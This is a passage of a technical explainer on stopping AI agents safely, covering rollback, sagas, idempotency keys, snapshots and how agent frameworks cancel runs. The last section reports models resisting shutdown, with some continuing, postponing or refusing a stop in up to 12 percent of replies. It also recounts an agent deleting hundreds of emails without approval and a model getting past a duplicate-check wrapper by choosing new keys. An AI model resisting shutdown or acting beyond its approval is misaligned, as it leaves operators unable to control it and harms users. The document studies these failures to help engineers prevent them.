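| Locks, files and rented machines | Left for another program or a person to deal with | Released if the cleanup works and finishes |
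| Account of what happened | The last saved record, which may be out of date | A newer record, but possibly a false report of completion |
| Cached text from an abandoned branch | Gone if the process holding it ends | May survive in a session that stays open |

Whether a graceful or a forced stop is better depends heavily on whether the operator wants the agent's next action. Suppose each of the 50 agents from the earlier calculation is due to refund 80 dollars in its current cycle. If the operator asks them to finish the current step and stop, up to 50 more refunds go out, worth 4,000 dollars, and the harnesses record nearly all of them. If the operator kills them, most of those refunds never happen, but on average one goes through without a record. In a routine restart, that one unrecorded refund is the worse outcome, because the customers were owed the money anyway and somebody must now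 search 50 accounts for a possible double payment. If a fault has made the agents refund strangers, keeping most of the 4,000 dollars is worth the search.

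## What can rollback undo after a stop?

Rollback returns stored state to an earlier point, so it works only on state that the operator controls and has recorded. For the account-closing agent, this means the company's database and the files on the company's machines. The 80-dollar refund needs a compensation, which is a new action that offsets the earlier one. Nothing can retract the email.

### How a database survives a kill

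Databases group changes into transactions, which take effect completely or not at all, and protect them with write-ahead logging. Before a database writes changed data to its permanent place on disk, it writes a log entry with the old and new values. It reports a transaction as committed only once the log is on disk up to and including the commit entry, but it can write the changed data to its permanent place later.

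ARIES, a recovery algorithm that Mohan and colleagues published in 1992, uses such a log to repair a database when it restarts. Suppose transactions A and B are each closing an account when the database is killed just after the fifth log entry.

| Entry | Transaction | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Account 17, status: open → closed |
| 2 | B | Account 23, status: open → closed |
| 3 | A | Account 17, balance: 80 → 0 |
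| 4 | A | Commit |
| 5 | B | Account 23, balance: 50 → 0 |

The database keeps its data in blocks called pages, and each page carries the number of the latest log entry it reflects. Suppose the page with account 17 last reached the disk before entry 1. The disk then still shows the account open with 80 dollars, although A committed. The page with account 23 reached the disk just before the kill and includes both of B's changes, although B never committed. Recovery corrects both errors in three passes:

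1. Analysis reads the log forward from the last checkpoint and finds that A committed and B did not.
2. Redo reads forward again and reapplies every change that is newer than its page. It repeats entries 1 and 3 on account 17, and skips entries 2 and 5 because account 23's page already includes them.
3. Undo works backwards through B's entries, setting account 23's balance back to 50 dollars and then its status back to open.

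Undo logs each change it reverses, here as entries 6 and 7. Entry 6 also records which change to reverse next, so if recovery is killed at that point, the next recovery continues by reversing the status change. An operator can therefore kill the recovery process as safely as the database.

### Why one transaction cannot cover an agent's run

A developer could put the whole account closure in one transaction to let the database undo it after any stop, but one problem is how long the transaction would stay open. A database commonly locks the records a transaction has changed until the transaction ends, so that nobody acts on changes it may still undo. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) describes long transactions holding on to a database's resources and delaying shorter ones. An agent's run can take hours, or wait overnight for a person's approval, and the customer's record would stay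 locked throughout.

The harder obstacle is that an agent may act on systems that other parties own. Several databases can commit together only if they share a protocol in which each guarantees that it can commit, then waits for a joint decision. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) notes that arbitrary web services, mail servers and filesystems offer no such protocol. Software built on top of them therefore cannot guarantee that two irreversible actions either both happen or both fail.

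### Sagas

Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed splitting a long transaction into a saga, a sequence of steps T1 to Tn that each commit separately. The developer pairs each step with a compensation, C1 to Cn. If the saga stops after step Tk, the system runs the compensations in reverse order, from Ck back to C1, so that each one starts from roughly the state its step left. If the stop interrupts a step midway, that step needs no compensation because the database undoes it, as it did transaction B.

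| Step | Compensation | What the compensation cannot change |
|---|---|---|
| T1: mark the account closed | C1: reopen it | Other programs may already have acted on the closure |
| T2: refund 80 dollars | C2: charge 80 dollars | The charge may fail, and the customer sees two payments |
| T3: email a confirmation | C3: email a correction | The customer has read the first email |
| T4: start the data export | C4: cancel the job and delete its output | Someone may have downloaded a copy |

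If the customer withdraws the request after T3, the saga runs C3, C2 and C1. This strictly reversed order is a problem because C3 tells the customer that the account is open again before C2 and C1 have run. If the new charge then fails, the correction is wrong too. The developer can avoid this by making the email the last step, so that any earlier stop happens before the customer has received anything.

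Whether a compensation exists depends on the service. *NaSh* (2025), a design for a command line that a language model operates, lists calls that a service can reverse only within a time limit, calls where it can reverse the action but not the payment, and calls it cannot reverse. It proposes that every reply state how to undo the call and by when. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep state between sessions, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works.

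### Who runs the compensations?

After a graceful stop, the harness can compensate for its own run because it still has the refund's identifier in memory and can wait for a reply that is on its way. After a kill, another process has to compensate using only what the harness wrote to disk. This makes Joshi's rule of logging each call before it starts essential, and the entry must also include the call's arguments and the information needed to compensate for it. The recovery process should start only when the old run can no longer act, for example because a fence (a check outside the run) blocks its further side effects.

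*Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, distinguishes three cases, depending on where a log like this breaks off. If the log has no entry for the refund, the harness never sent it. If the log has an entry and the software can certify that sending had not begun, recovery can cancel the entry. If sending may have begun, the outcome stays unknown until the payment service supplies evidence, and a saga has to wait for that evidence before it runs C2.

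In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) measured what each part of such a system contributes. The experiment replayed 96 recorded model responses on Windows and Linux, with crashes and other faults at chosen points, and compared the system's log with an independent record of what had happened at the target. The full system combined a durable log, a target that detected repeated requests, and a check with the target after each crash. It repeated no actions in 200 crash and replay tests, while simpler versions repeated 117 actions.

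Tests with parts of the system removed showed that recovery requires more than avoiding duplicates. Without the log and its related functions, the system still made no duplicates, but in one set of tests, none of the 170 effects had a final entry in its records. It also recovered in only 200 of 300 tests, while the full system recovered in all 300. With the log but without the check after a crash, all 100 actions that had taken effect just before a crash stayed unresolved, so an operator making payments would avoid paying anyone twice but would not know who had been paid.

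The full system handled about one-seventh as many actions per second as the simplest version. The lower throughput would barely slow an agent that makes one outside change every 20 seconds. Xu tested a single machine with a simulated target, so the figures apply to this implementation, not to commercial services.

### Idempotency keys

An idempotency key is an identifier that the caller sends with a request. The payment service stores the key with the outcome of the refund. If the same key arrives again, the service returns the stored outcome without moving any money. Compensations need their own keys, or a recovery process could charge the customer twice if someone kills and restarts it.

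A recovery process can then go through the log section by section and resend whatever is unresolved. Li proves that resending with the same key until an acknowledgement arrives carries out the action exactly once, provided that the service executes each key at most once. Resending ensures that at least one request gets through, and the shared key prevents more than one from taking effect. This holds even when the original request is still on its way, a case that checking alone cannot resolve. When Li's simulated services accepted keys on every write, agents attached them in 98 percent of runs and the duplicate rate fell from 28 to 4 percent. In every remaining case, the agent had either left the key off its first attempt or changed it when retrying.

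Keys also expire. *The Defect Is in the Arithmetic Between the Files* (2026), a study of payment software, notes that the draft internet standard for idempotency keys lets each service choose how long to keep them. Suppose a payment service keeps keys for 24 hours and an operator kills the agent on Friday afternoon. If somebody resumes the run on Monday, the service no longer recognises the key and issues a second refund.

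A key gives no protection if it changes with every attempt. LangChain tells developers to store the key durably before the step that uses it, or to derive it from stored information, because a key generated inside the step is lost if the step is interrupted. Khan gives the example of a key made from the word "refund" and the order number. If two different refunds share a key, the service refuses the second one, but that error is at least visible.

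### Why a resumed model is hard to replay

Some workflow engines recover a process by rerunning its code from the start and supplying the recorded result of each completed step. This works because ordinary code, given the same inputs, reaches the same point and makes the same next request. A language model may make a different request because, as Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ACRFence*, rounding differences in the hardware can change its text even at the setting meant to make its output repeatable.

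They tested the consequences with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the openly available model Qwen3-32B. The agent had to make a transfer through a simulated bank that detected duplicates by their reference number. It made a duplicate transfer in all ten trials that restored it to a checkpoint before the transfer, and in none of the ten trials without a restore. The bank's protection worked as designed, but the model wrote a new reference number each time, so the bank could not recognise the repeat.

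Making the model responsible for the key does not reliably solve this. Trofimov and Novikov gave a small model a wrapper that required a key for each action and returned the stored result if the key was reused. Harmful recoveries fell only from 6 of 17 without the wrapper to 5 of 17 with it. In a related test, the wrapper flagged repeated work three times, and each time the model got past it by choosing a new key. The sample is tiny and the model is weak, but Trofimov and Novikov also cite a study in which agents changed their keys in 29 of 66 recoveries.

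The harness can instead compute the key from the content of the call. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) uses a formula that combines the agent's identity, the type of action, its content and a time window. The key therefore changes if a resumed model words a payment note differently or if the run resumes in a later window. Trofimov and Novikov calculated that keys based on content would have caught every harmful action in 14 to 18 of 30 bad recoveries. The same keys would have wrongly matched actions that the task required in 30 runs, for example when an agent had emptied a shopping cart and needed to add the same product again.

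It is safer for the harness to save the exact call and its key before sending it. After a restart, the harness resends that call and gives the model the result before asking it for anything new. This order matters because a resumed model can also choose a different action. If it offers 80 dollars of store credit instead of finishing the refund, no key links the credit to the refund, and the customer may receive both.

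Rollback can also let an agent reuse an old approval. In another test by Zheng and colleagues, an agent used a manager's single-use approval to delete one customer's data. Somebody then rewound the agent to the moment before the deletion and told it to delete another customer's data. The second deletion succeeded when the service checked only that the approval was genuine, and failed when the service kept its own list of used approvals. Wu and colleagues describe the general problem as an approval for one course of action carrying over into a replay that takes a different one.

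### Holding side effects back

Rollback has less to undo if the harness delays the agent's side effects until the end of the task. The harness can put the refund and the email in an outbox, a stored list of actions to carry out later, and release them only when the whole task is ready to commit. If the operator kills the run before then, neither has been sent.

Developers using Atomix describe each tool and classify its effects. Atomix runs reversible actions, such as a hotel booking with free cancellation, immediately and compensates for them in reverse order if the transaction fails. It holds irreversible actions, such as emails, until the transaction commits, and sends the agent a message that the email is queued.

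Mohammadi and colleagues tested Atomix on simulated retail customer service, using GPT-4.1 and a 30 percent chance of a fault in each tool call. The agent completed 17 of 30 tasks cleanly (57 percent) with Atomix and 16 by restoring a checkpoint and replaying from it, so the experiment shows no real difference between the two. With the other methods, including sagas, it completed between 0 and 7 percent.

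In 500 trials where a transaction failed or had to be abandoned, Atomix sent none of the emails that should have been held back, while checkpoint replay sent 200 and sagas sent 400. All of these methods delivered the 500 legitimate emails in a parallel test. But when the experimenters deliberately misclassified the email tool, Atomix let through 300 of 500, so its protection depends on the developer's labels. It added only a few microseconds of delay per call. The tests are weaker evidence about kills, because the prototype runs in a single process and its protection against duplicates after a crash has had only small-scale unit tests.

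Holding effects back has limits that better engineering cannot remove. The agent cannot use the result of an action that has not happened, such as a customer's answer to an email still in the outbox. The commit also takes time, and if the harness crashes after releasing the refund but before releasing the email, the customer gets the money without an explanation. The outbox therefore still needs a durable log and idempotency keys, although the dangerous period is now only the release rather than the whole run.

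### Snapshots of files and sandboxes

A snapshot can undo changes on the operator's own machines that a log of individual actions might miss. Agent products differ in what they save. According to Wu and colleagues, LangGraph and CrewAI save the conversation and task progress, the general-purpose agent Hermes and the coding agent Cline save project files, and the sandbox service E2B saves an entire isolated environment, including running programs.

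Restoring only part of this state can be worse than restoring none. Wu and colleagues had Hermes remove malicious code from a project, scan the clean version and record that it had passed. They then triggered an error and restored the files to how they were before the cleaning. The record of the successful scan survived, so the agent released the malicious version as safe.

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) combine snapshots with an outbox in *Cordon*, which gives the agent a shadow copy of the files and copies the changes to the real files only after checking the task as a whole. They compared it with Git, the standard tool for tracking versions of code, by scripting five kinds of failed agent step and rolling each back three times. Cordon restored the files exactly in a median of 4.17 milliseconds, and work could resume in all 15 trials. Git's ordinary restore left a median of 73 differences,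 mostly because it ignores files it does not track, and work could not resume in any trial. A more thorough Git cleanup succeeded in 12 trials but missed a change in file permissions.

Cordon slows the agent's normal work somewhat. On 45 risky tasks, the average time rose from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds, including the wait for a person to approve every flagged action. Cordon had no measurable effect on success in two standard benchmarks. After a crash, it cancels tasks that were still preparing to act and finishes those that had reached a consistent commit. It leaves a partly executed command for a person to review, because the log cannot show how far the command got.

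*DeltaBox* (Dong, Du et al., 2026) saves files and running programs together, so that a program never resumes with files from a different moment. It is fast because it saves only changes. For files, it freezes the current layer of changes and starts a new one on top. For programs, it keeps a frozen copy from which it can quickly start another. Saving takes 10.83 milliseconds and happens while the agent waits for the model's next reply. Restoring takes 1.86 milliseconds on average. On the same coding tasks, E2B needed 1,072 milliseconds to save and 425 to restore.

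Dong and colleagues built DeltaBox for agents that try many solutions and backtrack, so they measured its speed, not recovery from an operator's kill. Still, at these speeds a harness could take a snapshot before every command, and a kill would lose at most one step of local work. No snapshot, from DeltaBox or any other system, includes the payment service. Restoring the sandbox to a moment before the refund erases the local record of the payment, but the customer still has the money.

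### Crash-only software

*Crash-Only Software* (Candea and Fox, 2003) argues that internet services may not need any other way to stop if they must survive a kill anyway. No developer can rule out crashes, so every program needs recovery code. A separate clean shutdown adds more code, ways to change stored state, and bugs. The paper proposes a single external off switch, such as SIGKILL, that works even if the program is malfunctioning. Starting the program always runs recovery, so the recovery code is used regularly instead of for the first time in an emergency.

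Crashing can also be quicker than shutting down cleanly. In an informal comparison, Candea and Fox restarted Windows XP in 61 seconds with a clean shutdown and in 48 seconds after a crash, and two other systems showed a similar difference. They lost no important data in either case.

An agent's harness can meet several of Candea and Fox's conditions by keeping all important state in a database that survives crashes, putting a time limit on every request, and holding locks and rented machines on leases that expire. But Candea and Fox restrict their argument to systems that handle many short requests inside one data center and under one owner. The account-closing agent depends on a payment company and a mail server, and one run may last for hours.

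For an operation that is unsafe to repeat, Candea and Fox offer three choices: roll it back, compensate for it, or tolerate the inconsistency that a retry causes. A company can probably tolerate sending a confirmation email twice, but not paying an 80-dollar refund twice. If the payment service honours idempotency keys, however, the refund is safe to repeat. Crash-only design therefore suits an agent if each of its side effects can be safely repeated, rolled back, compensated for or tolerated. It fails when a payment service has neither idempotency keys nor a reliable list of refunds, because there is then no reliable way to check whether a refund has already been paid.

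Always killing an agent leaves some changes unrecorded, even if the agent is suited to being stopped this way. In the earlier calculation, about 2 percent of kills landed between a side effect and its record, so killing 50 agents for a nightly update would leave roughly one unrecorded change every night. A wait of less than a second for the reply would avoid most of these. On a stop request, the harness can refuse new tool calls, save the replies to open ones and exit. It can leave every compensation to the recovery process, which it needs anyway, so it does not require the elaborate shutdown code that Candea and Fox warn against.

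## How do agent frameworks stop a run, and do its side effects stop too?

Many developers build agents on a framework, which supplies most of the harness and functions for stopping a run. These functions generally prevent the run from starting new steps, but a tool call already under way may still finish. If its side effect occurs after the caller (the person or program that asked for the stop) has received confirmation of the stop, it is called an orphaned effect. Khan tested six frameworks and produced orphaned effects in all of them.

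### Cancelling, rolling back and draining in LangGraph

LangGraph runs an agent in rounds, each of which executes one or more steps that the developer has written as functions. LangChain's server for hosting these agents can cancel a run in two ways. The default, `interrupt`, stops the worker program executing the run and marks the run as interrupted. It deletes nothing, so the operator can read the run's history or resume the run from the last completed step. This option shares its name with a LangGraph function that pauses a run for a person's approval instead of cancelling it.

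The other way, `rollback`, stops the run, then deletes its record and every checkpoint it created, returning the conversation to its state before the run. LangChain recommends this when a user abandons a request, to "fully discard a run and its effects". But it can discard only the effects stored on the server, because the function has no connection to the payment service. If the operator rolls back the account-closing agent just after the refund, the customer keeps the 80 dollars and the server loses its record of the payment. The identifier needed for a compensation is also lost, unless the company's own logs contain it. If the customer then writes again, the model receives a conversation with no refund in it and may issue another. For an agent with side effects, `interrupt` is therefore safer even when nobody plans to resume the run.

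By default, the cancel request returns once the server has accepted it, and the run stops some time later. With the `wait` setting, the request returns only when the run has ended. An operator who wants to check the payment service for a stray refund needs at least that setting, or the check may happen before the run ends. The server can also cancel every running or pending run at once. Developers can set it to cancel a run automatically when the user's connection drops, so a weak phone signal could stop the agent between the refund and the email.

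LangGraph 1.2 added the third method, `request_drain`, which starts the drain described earlier and lets the current round finish. According to LangChain's *RunControl*, the call only changes one value in memory, much like the flag that many SIGTERM handlers set. LangGraph checks this value between rounds, and a long step can also read it and finish early. LangChain notes that the call does not cancel running tasks or end threads, so a developer who sets a time limit on the drain needs a separate cancellation to enforce it.

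### Safe points in the OpenAI Agents SDK and Eino

In the Python version of the OpenAI Agents SDK, `cancel()` stops a streamed run immediately, while its `after_turn` option lets the current turn finish first. A turn is one reply from the model and its tool calls, so with `after_turn` a refund in progress would complete and the harness would record it. With either option, the run is not over until its stream of events ends. OpenAI explains that the SDK may still be saving the conversation or the state of an approval after the last visible word. OpenAI's *Streaming* gives similar advice for the JavaScript version, and tells developers to continue an unfinished turn from the saved state instead of sending a new message.

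These functions act on the developer's own program. Stopping the model's reply on OpenAI's servers is a separate operation, which works only for replies that the developer started in background mode, according to OpenAI's *Cancel a response*.

Eino, a framework for the Go programming language, lets the caller choose a safe point, where the run can stop without leaving a step half done. CloudWeGo's *Agent Cancel and TurnLoop Quick Start* describes three modes: cancel immediately, after the current model reply, or after all current tool calls. The caller can combine the last two, and Eino then stops at whichever point comes first. If the account-closing agent stops after the model's reply, that reply might contain a refund call that the harness has not yet run. If it stops after the tool calls, the refund has gone out and the harness has received the result.

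A run may never reach its safe point, for instance if a tool hangs. CloudWeGo therefore tells developers to always set a timeout, after which Eino cancels the run immediately. The caller can also make the stop more forceful by calling Eino's stop function again. Afterwards the caller learns whether the run stopped at a safe point, needed immediate cancellation, or had already finished on its own. If it had already finished, the stop came too late and every side effect of the run probably happened.

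This sequence looks like SIGTERM followed by SIGKILL, but its last step is weaker because Go has no function that lets one part of a program kill another. The sample agent in CloudWeGo's guide stops because its own code watches for the cancellation while it waits.

### Cancellation and termination in Temporal

Temporal divides a job into a workflow, which decides what happens next, and activities, which do the work, such as sending a refund. Both run in worker programs on the operator's machines, while Temporal's server keeps the history. *Interrupt a Workflow Execution* compares cancellation to SIGTERM and termination to killing a process, and recommends termination only for a workflow that is stuck and cannot be cancelled normally.

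Terminating a Temporal workflow forces the workflow to end, but unlike killing a process, it doesn't stop a tool call that is already running as an activity. According to a reply in the Temporal forum thread *What exactly happens when we do terminate and cancel a workflow?*, the server ends the workflow in its own records without notifying the workers, so the activity continues to run. If the operator terminates the account-closing workflow during the refund activity, the customer can still receive the money. If the workflow is only waiting on a timer before the refund, the activity never starts.

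A running Temporal activity learns of a cancellation only through its heartbeats, except for local activities, which run in the same worker as the workflow and can be cancelled without heartbeats. The cancellation reaches the activity's code as an error at the next opportunity. The code can catch the error to clean up, but must then raise it again, or the activity will not count as cancelled.

### Why an immediate cancel needs cooperation

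A framework's cancel function runs inside the harness, so it can only use the methods that the programming language provides for stopping other code in the same program. Most Python frameworks rely on asyncio, which runs many tasks in a single thread. A task runs until it reaches an `await`, where it waits for something and lets other tasks run. Cancelling a task raises an error inside it at the next `await`, so the cancellation has no effect if the task never reaches one.

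Many tools use ordinary libraries that block while they wait. Running such a tool directly would freeze the harness until the tool finished, so frameworks usually run it in a separate worker thread while an asyncio task waits for the result. Cancelling the task ends the wait, but the thread keeps running because Python has no safe way for a program to kill one of its own threads.

Suppose a refund tool takes one second to look up the customer's balance and then sends the refund. The user presses Stop after 0.4 seconds.

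| Seconds | Tool written for asyncio | Tool running in a worker thread |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The tool requests the balance and waits | The thread requests the balance while the harness waits for the thread |
| 0.4 | The cancellation ends the tool | The cancellation ends the harness's wait, and the harness reports the run as cancelled |
| 1.0 | Nothing happens | The thread receives the balance and sends 80 dollars |

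The user sees the same confirmation in both cases. Even the asyncio tool is safe to cancel only until it sends the refund request. If the cancellation arrives while the tool is waiting for the payment service to reply, the tool stops, but whether the refund goes through is as uncertain as after a kill.

*Airlock*'s comparison of seven frameworks and protocols fits this explanation. In the OpenAI Agents SDK, cancelling a run stops asyncio tools at their next `await` but does not stop other tools. AutoGen, an older Microsoft framework, cancels asyncio tools and kills the separate processes in which it executes code, but lets other tools and the current message finish. In Microsoft's Semantic Kernel, agents that have already received a message continue. Google's A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, attempts to cancel a task "but success is not guaranteed". CrewAI has no stop or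 cancel function of its own, only limits on time and iterations.

| Stop function | When the run stops | Tool call already under way |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph `interrupt` or `rollback` | Soon after the request | May have started, and may finish |
| LangGraph `request_drain` | After the current round | Finishes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK `cancel()` | Immediately | Stops at its next `await`, or finishes if it has none |
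| OpenAI Agents SDK `after_turn` | After the current turn | Finishes |
| Eino, after tool calls | When the current tool calls end, or at the timeout | Finishes unless the timeout comes first |
| Temporal cancellation | When the workflow's code has cleaned up | Can stop if it sends heartbeats |
| Temporal termination | Immediately | Continues |

### What happens to side effects after a cancel?

Khan tested whether frameworks meet four conditions. B1 is the expectation about approval pauses described earlier, and B4 is the one about cancellations and timeouts. B2 requires that a rejected side effect never happens, and B3 requires that a resumed run carries out each side effect at most once.

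The tests covered LangGraph, its JavaScript version LangGraph.js, LlamaIndex Workflows, the OpenAI Agents SDK, CrewAI, and Microsoft Agent Framework, which succeeds AutoGen and Semantic Kernel. Each test was the smallest program that could reveal one kind of failure. It used no model, because a framework handles a tool call the same way whichever model requested it. The tool's side effect was a single log entry, written at the commit point. Khan decided beforehand what would count as a failure, and each result was the same in at least three separate computing environments, so the failures were probably not accidents of timing. However, one researcher designed all the tests.

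In the main cancellation test, the program cancelled a run while a tool was running in a worker thread. All five Python frameworks failed because the tool's side effect still happened after the caller saw the cancellation. LlamaIndex's own function for cancelling a run raised an error inside the workflow but did not affect the thread. When the same tool used asyncio throughout, cancellation prevented the side effect in all three frameworks tested (LangGraph, Microsoft Agent Framework and the OpenAI Agents SDK).

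LangGraph.js failed even with a tool of the second kind. It accepts a cancellation through JavaScript's standard abort signal, but JavaScript cannot interrupt a promise, the object that represents work still in progress. The framework acknowledged the abort, but the side effect still happened afterward. A JavaScript tool can check the signal just before it sends a refund, but the developer has to write that check. A stop that worked in Python could therefore fail after a company moves its agent to JavaScript, even if the agent's design stays the same.

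| | Thread tool after a cancel | Asyncio or promise tool after a cancel | Tool still running at a timeout | Work before an approval pause, on resume | Neighbouring side effect during an approval pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Lands | Stopped | Lands | Repeated | Lands |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Lands | No result | Stopped | Not repeated | Lands |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Lands | Stopped | Lands | Not repeated | Lands |
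| OpenAI Agents SDK | Lands | Stopped | Asyncio tool stopped; timeout refused for other tools | Not repeated | Lands |
| CrewAI | Lands | No result | Lands before the caller gets the error | No result | No approval before a tool runs |
| LangGraph.js | Does not apply | Lands | Lands | Repeated | Lands |

These results show that orphaned effects can happen but not how often, which depends on how long each tool works before its commit point. The 50 agents in the earlier calculation have 20-second cycles. If each refund tool spends three seconds of that cycle in a worker thread before it sends the money, a cancellation at a random moment has a 15 percent chance (3/20) of falling within those three seconds. If the operator cancels all 50 runs, about seven or eight refunds will go out after the harnesses have reported that the runs stopped (50 × 0.15 = 7.5). The harnesses won't record these refunds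 because nothing is waiting for the threads to finish.

Killing the 50 processes at the same moment would have ended all of those threads before they sent anything, though about one refund would still have gone unrecorded, as in the earlier calculation. A framework's cancel function can therefore leave more unrecorded payments than a kill if the process stays alive long enough for its threads to finish.

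### Timeouts

The frameworks differed more in how they handled timeouts. LlamaIndex passed Khan's test. The OpenAI Agents SDK stopped asyncio tools on time and raised an error as soon as the developer tried to set a timeout for any other kind of tool. This is sensible, since the SDK could not have enforced the limit.

LangGraph and Microsoft Agent Framework had no time limit for a whole run in the versions tested, so Khan set a deadline in the Python program around them. In both frameworks, the side effect occurred after the program had reported the timeout. LangGraph.js failed in the same way.

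Unlike all of these, CrewAI kept the caller waiting past the deadline until the tool had finished and its side effect had occurred, then returned a timeout error. This technically satisfies condition B4, because nothing happens after the caller sees the timeout. But a caller who takes "timed out" to mean "not done" will probably retry. Joshi's harness Crewroom had a similar fault.

LangGraph has time limits for single steps, which Khan did not test. They work only for asyncio steps, and LangGraph rejects a timeout on any other step when the developer builds the graph. This resembles the OpenAI SDK's refusal, but LangChain also suggests getting around the restriction by running the blocking code in a worker thread from inside an asyncio step. A timeout would then end the wait but leave the thread running, as a cancellation does.

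Automatic retries could make this worse. LangGraph treats a timeout as a retryable error, so if the developer has set a retry policy, a second attempt may start while the first thread is still running. Before the retry, LangGraph discards what the first attempt wrote to the run's own state, but this does not affect the payment service. Without an idempotency key, the customer could receive 160 dollars.

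### Side effects that happen twice on resume

A run can also repeat a side effect without a cancellation or crash. Khan wrote a step that performed a side effect and then paused for approval. When the approval arrived, both the Python and JavaScript versions of LangGraph repeated the side effect, because LangGraph restarts an interrupted step from the beginning, as its documentation states. If one step of the account-closing agent refunded 80 dollars and then asked a manager to approve the closure, the manager's approval would trigger a second refund.

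The other three frameworks tested did not repeat the work. Microsoft Agent Framework and the OpenAI Agents SDK store the results of completed work in the saved state they resume from, and LlamaIndex restores the progress of each step. Microsoft's framework also did not repeat work when a new process loaded the checkpoint.

On resume, LangGraph repeats only the work in the step that paused. Khan generated 1,000 random LangGraph workflows, each with one approval step. That step ran again on resume in all 1,000, but side effects in other completed steps happened exactly once. Moving the refund into its own step before the approval would therefore prevent the duplicate refund.

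A crash can break this separation. Khan found that LangGraph did not control the order in which it saved a completed step's results and the checkpoint that followed, even in the mode where it saves each checkpoint before continuing. After a crash at the same point in the save, one machine repeated the step and its side effects while another did not, so a test on a single machine could easily miss the fault. Several other developers reproduced the duplication on different operating systems.

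### The same tests on Temporal

Temporal avoids running completed work twice by reusing its recorded results, as the workflow engines described earlier do. Khan ran an activity before an approval pause, shut down the worker, and had a new worker replay the whole history. The activity's side effect happened only once. Automatic retries were off in all of these tests, so they could not have caused a duplicate or any other failure.

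The cancellation test compared two versions of one activity. The version that sent heartbeats received the cancellation and had no side effect. The other ran in a worker thread without heartbeats, and its side effect occurred after the cancellation had been reported to the caller. In the timeout test, an activity that outlasted its time limit also completed its side effect after the timeout had been reported to the caller. Khan notes that both behaviours are documented, so neither violates Temporal's guarantees.

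Moving an agent to a workflow engine therefore solves repeated work, but developers still have to write tools that check for cancellation. A refund tool's most useful check is a heartbeat just before it sends the request, though this won't catch a cancellation that arrives a moment later.

### Side effects during an approval pause

All five frameworks that can pause for approval before a tool runs held back the action awaiting a decision, but not other actions in the same round. Suppose an 80-dollar refund needs a manager's approval, but the email promising it to the customer does not. If the model requests both in one reply, the email can go out before the manager decides, so the customer may be promised a refund that the manager then rejects. A faster decision would not prevent this, because the email goes out in the same round that creates the pause.

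Khan also tested this with four live models on LangGraph. Each model attempted each of three tasks 100 times. In 215 of the 1,200 runs, a consequential action went ahead during the pause.

| Model | Runs in which the action went ahead (of 300) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 |
| DeepSeek | 0 |

The overall rate of 18 percent is a poor guide to ordinary use. In those 215 runs, the model requested the consequential action and a harmless lookup in the same reply. The test program then put the approval pause in one branch of the workflow and the consequential action in a parallel branch, where LangGraph always carries it out. Khan also chose the three tasks because they tend to produce such replies. A developer who puts the approval directly before the consequential action, in the same branch, gets much better protection. In the 1,000 random workflows,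 all 363 side effects that came after the approval step waited for the decision, while all 577 that ran in parallel with it in the same round went ahead.

The combination also did not appear on tau-bench, a more realistic benchmark that other researchers wrote to simulate customer service. GPT-4o and Claude produced 71 sets of tool calls that included a consequential action, and none of them also included a harmless lookup. The models usually gathered information first and acted afterwards.

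GPT-4o requested two or more consequential actions together, the more dangerous combination, in 9 of its 52 sets of tool calls. When Khan gave it tasks that called for two separate actions, such as deploying software and notifying a team, it requested both at once in all 500 runs. Closing an account is also such a task. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may group their tool calls differently.

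### Reports from users and later fixes

Khan searched the frameworks' public issue trackers and found 13 reports from other users that matched these failures. Six described work repeated on resume, and five described mistakes when several approval pauses were open at once. None of the five mentioned an action going ahead while somebody was deciding. The remaining two concerned cancellation. In one, part of a LangGraph agent did not stop when its run was cancelled. In the other, a LlamaIndex function continued to completion after its run was cancelled or timed out, although LlamaIndex had passed the timeout test.

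Nobody can calculate a failure rate from the thirteen reports, because the number of runs they came from is unknown. Users may also miss orphaned effects, since the harness shows the run as cancelled and the extra refund appears only at the payment service. Khan did not measure how often any of these failures happen in production, and could not test closed commercial platforms because outsiders can't run those frameworks on their own machines.

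By July 2026, LangGraph's maintainers had closed three bugs involving parallel approval pauses and merged a partial fix for single pauses. A maintainer's issue about steps with two pending approvals was still open, as was the fault in the order of saving, for which maintainers and other developers had proposed three fixes. Khan leaves the maintainers to decide which of the measured behaviours are bugs and which are deliberate.

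The cancellation behaviour seems to persist in releases later than those Khan tested. *Airlock* covers version 0.24.0 of the OpenAI Agents SDK, where Khan tested 0.17.7, and still lists tools that do not use asyncio as ones that a cancel cannot stop. It also covers LangGraph 1.2.16, where Khan tested 1.2.7, and notes that a tool call may already have started when the worker stops. This comparison is based on documentation and released code, not on a repeat of Khan's tests.

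Developers can run a similar test on their own setup by replacing the refund tool with one that waits five seconds and then writes a line to a file, starting a run, and cancelling it after two seconds. If the line appears in the file, the real tool would have sent the money. The stand-in must wait the same way as the real tool, because one that waits with asyncio would pass the test even if the real refund ran in a worker thread.

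## Do AI models comply when told to stop?

A stop request sent to the model as a message ends the run only if the model complies. In tests, seven recent models continued the task, postponed the shutdown or refused it in 0 to 12 percent of replies, depending on the model and the type of task. Two older models in a smaller experiment never stopped.

### Why a model may carry on

A model receives its task, instructions, tool results and the stop request as one long text. Perez describes an instruction to stop, however firm, as just one more consideration the model weighs. For the account-closing agent, most of that text is about closing the account, and the stop request may be a single line at the end.

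A genuine stop request can also look like an attack if it arrives in a tool's output. Anyone who can write a web page or support email that an agent reads can put instructions in it, which is known as prompt injection. Developers therefore train models to give text from tools less authority than instructions from the operator.

An agent can also lose an instruction during compaction, when the harness summarizes older parts of a conversation that has grown too long for the model. The summary may omit the instruction. In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, reported that this had happened with OpenClaw, an agent that manages email and calendars. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had told it to suggest what to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she approved. This had worked for weeks on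 a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction. The agent lost the instruction and deleted hundreds of emails.

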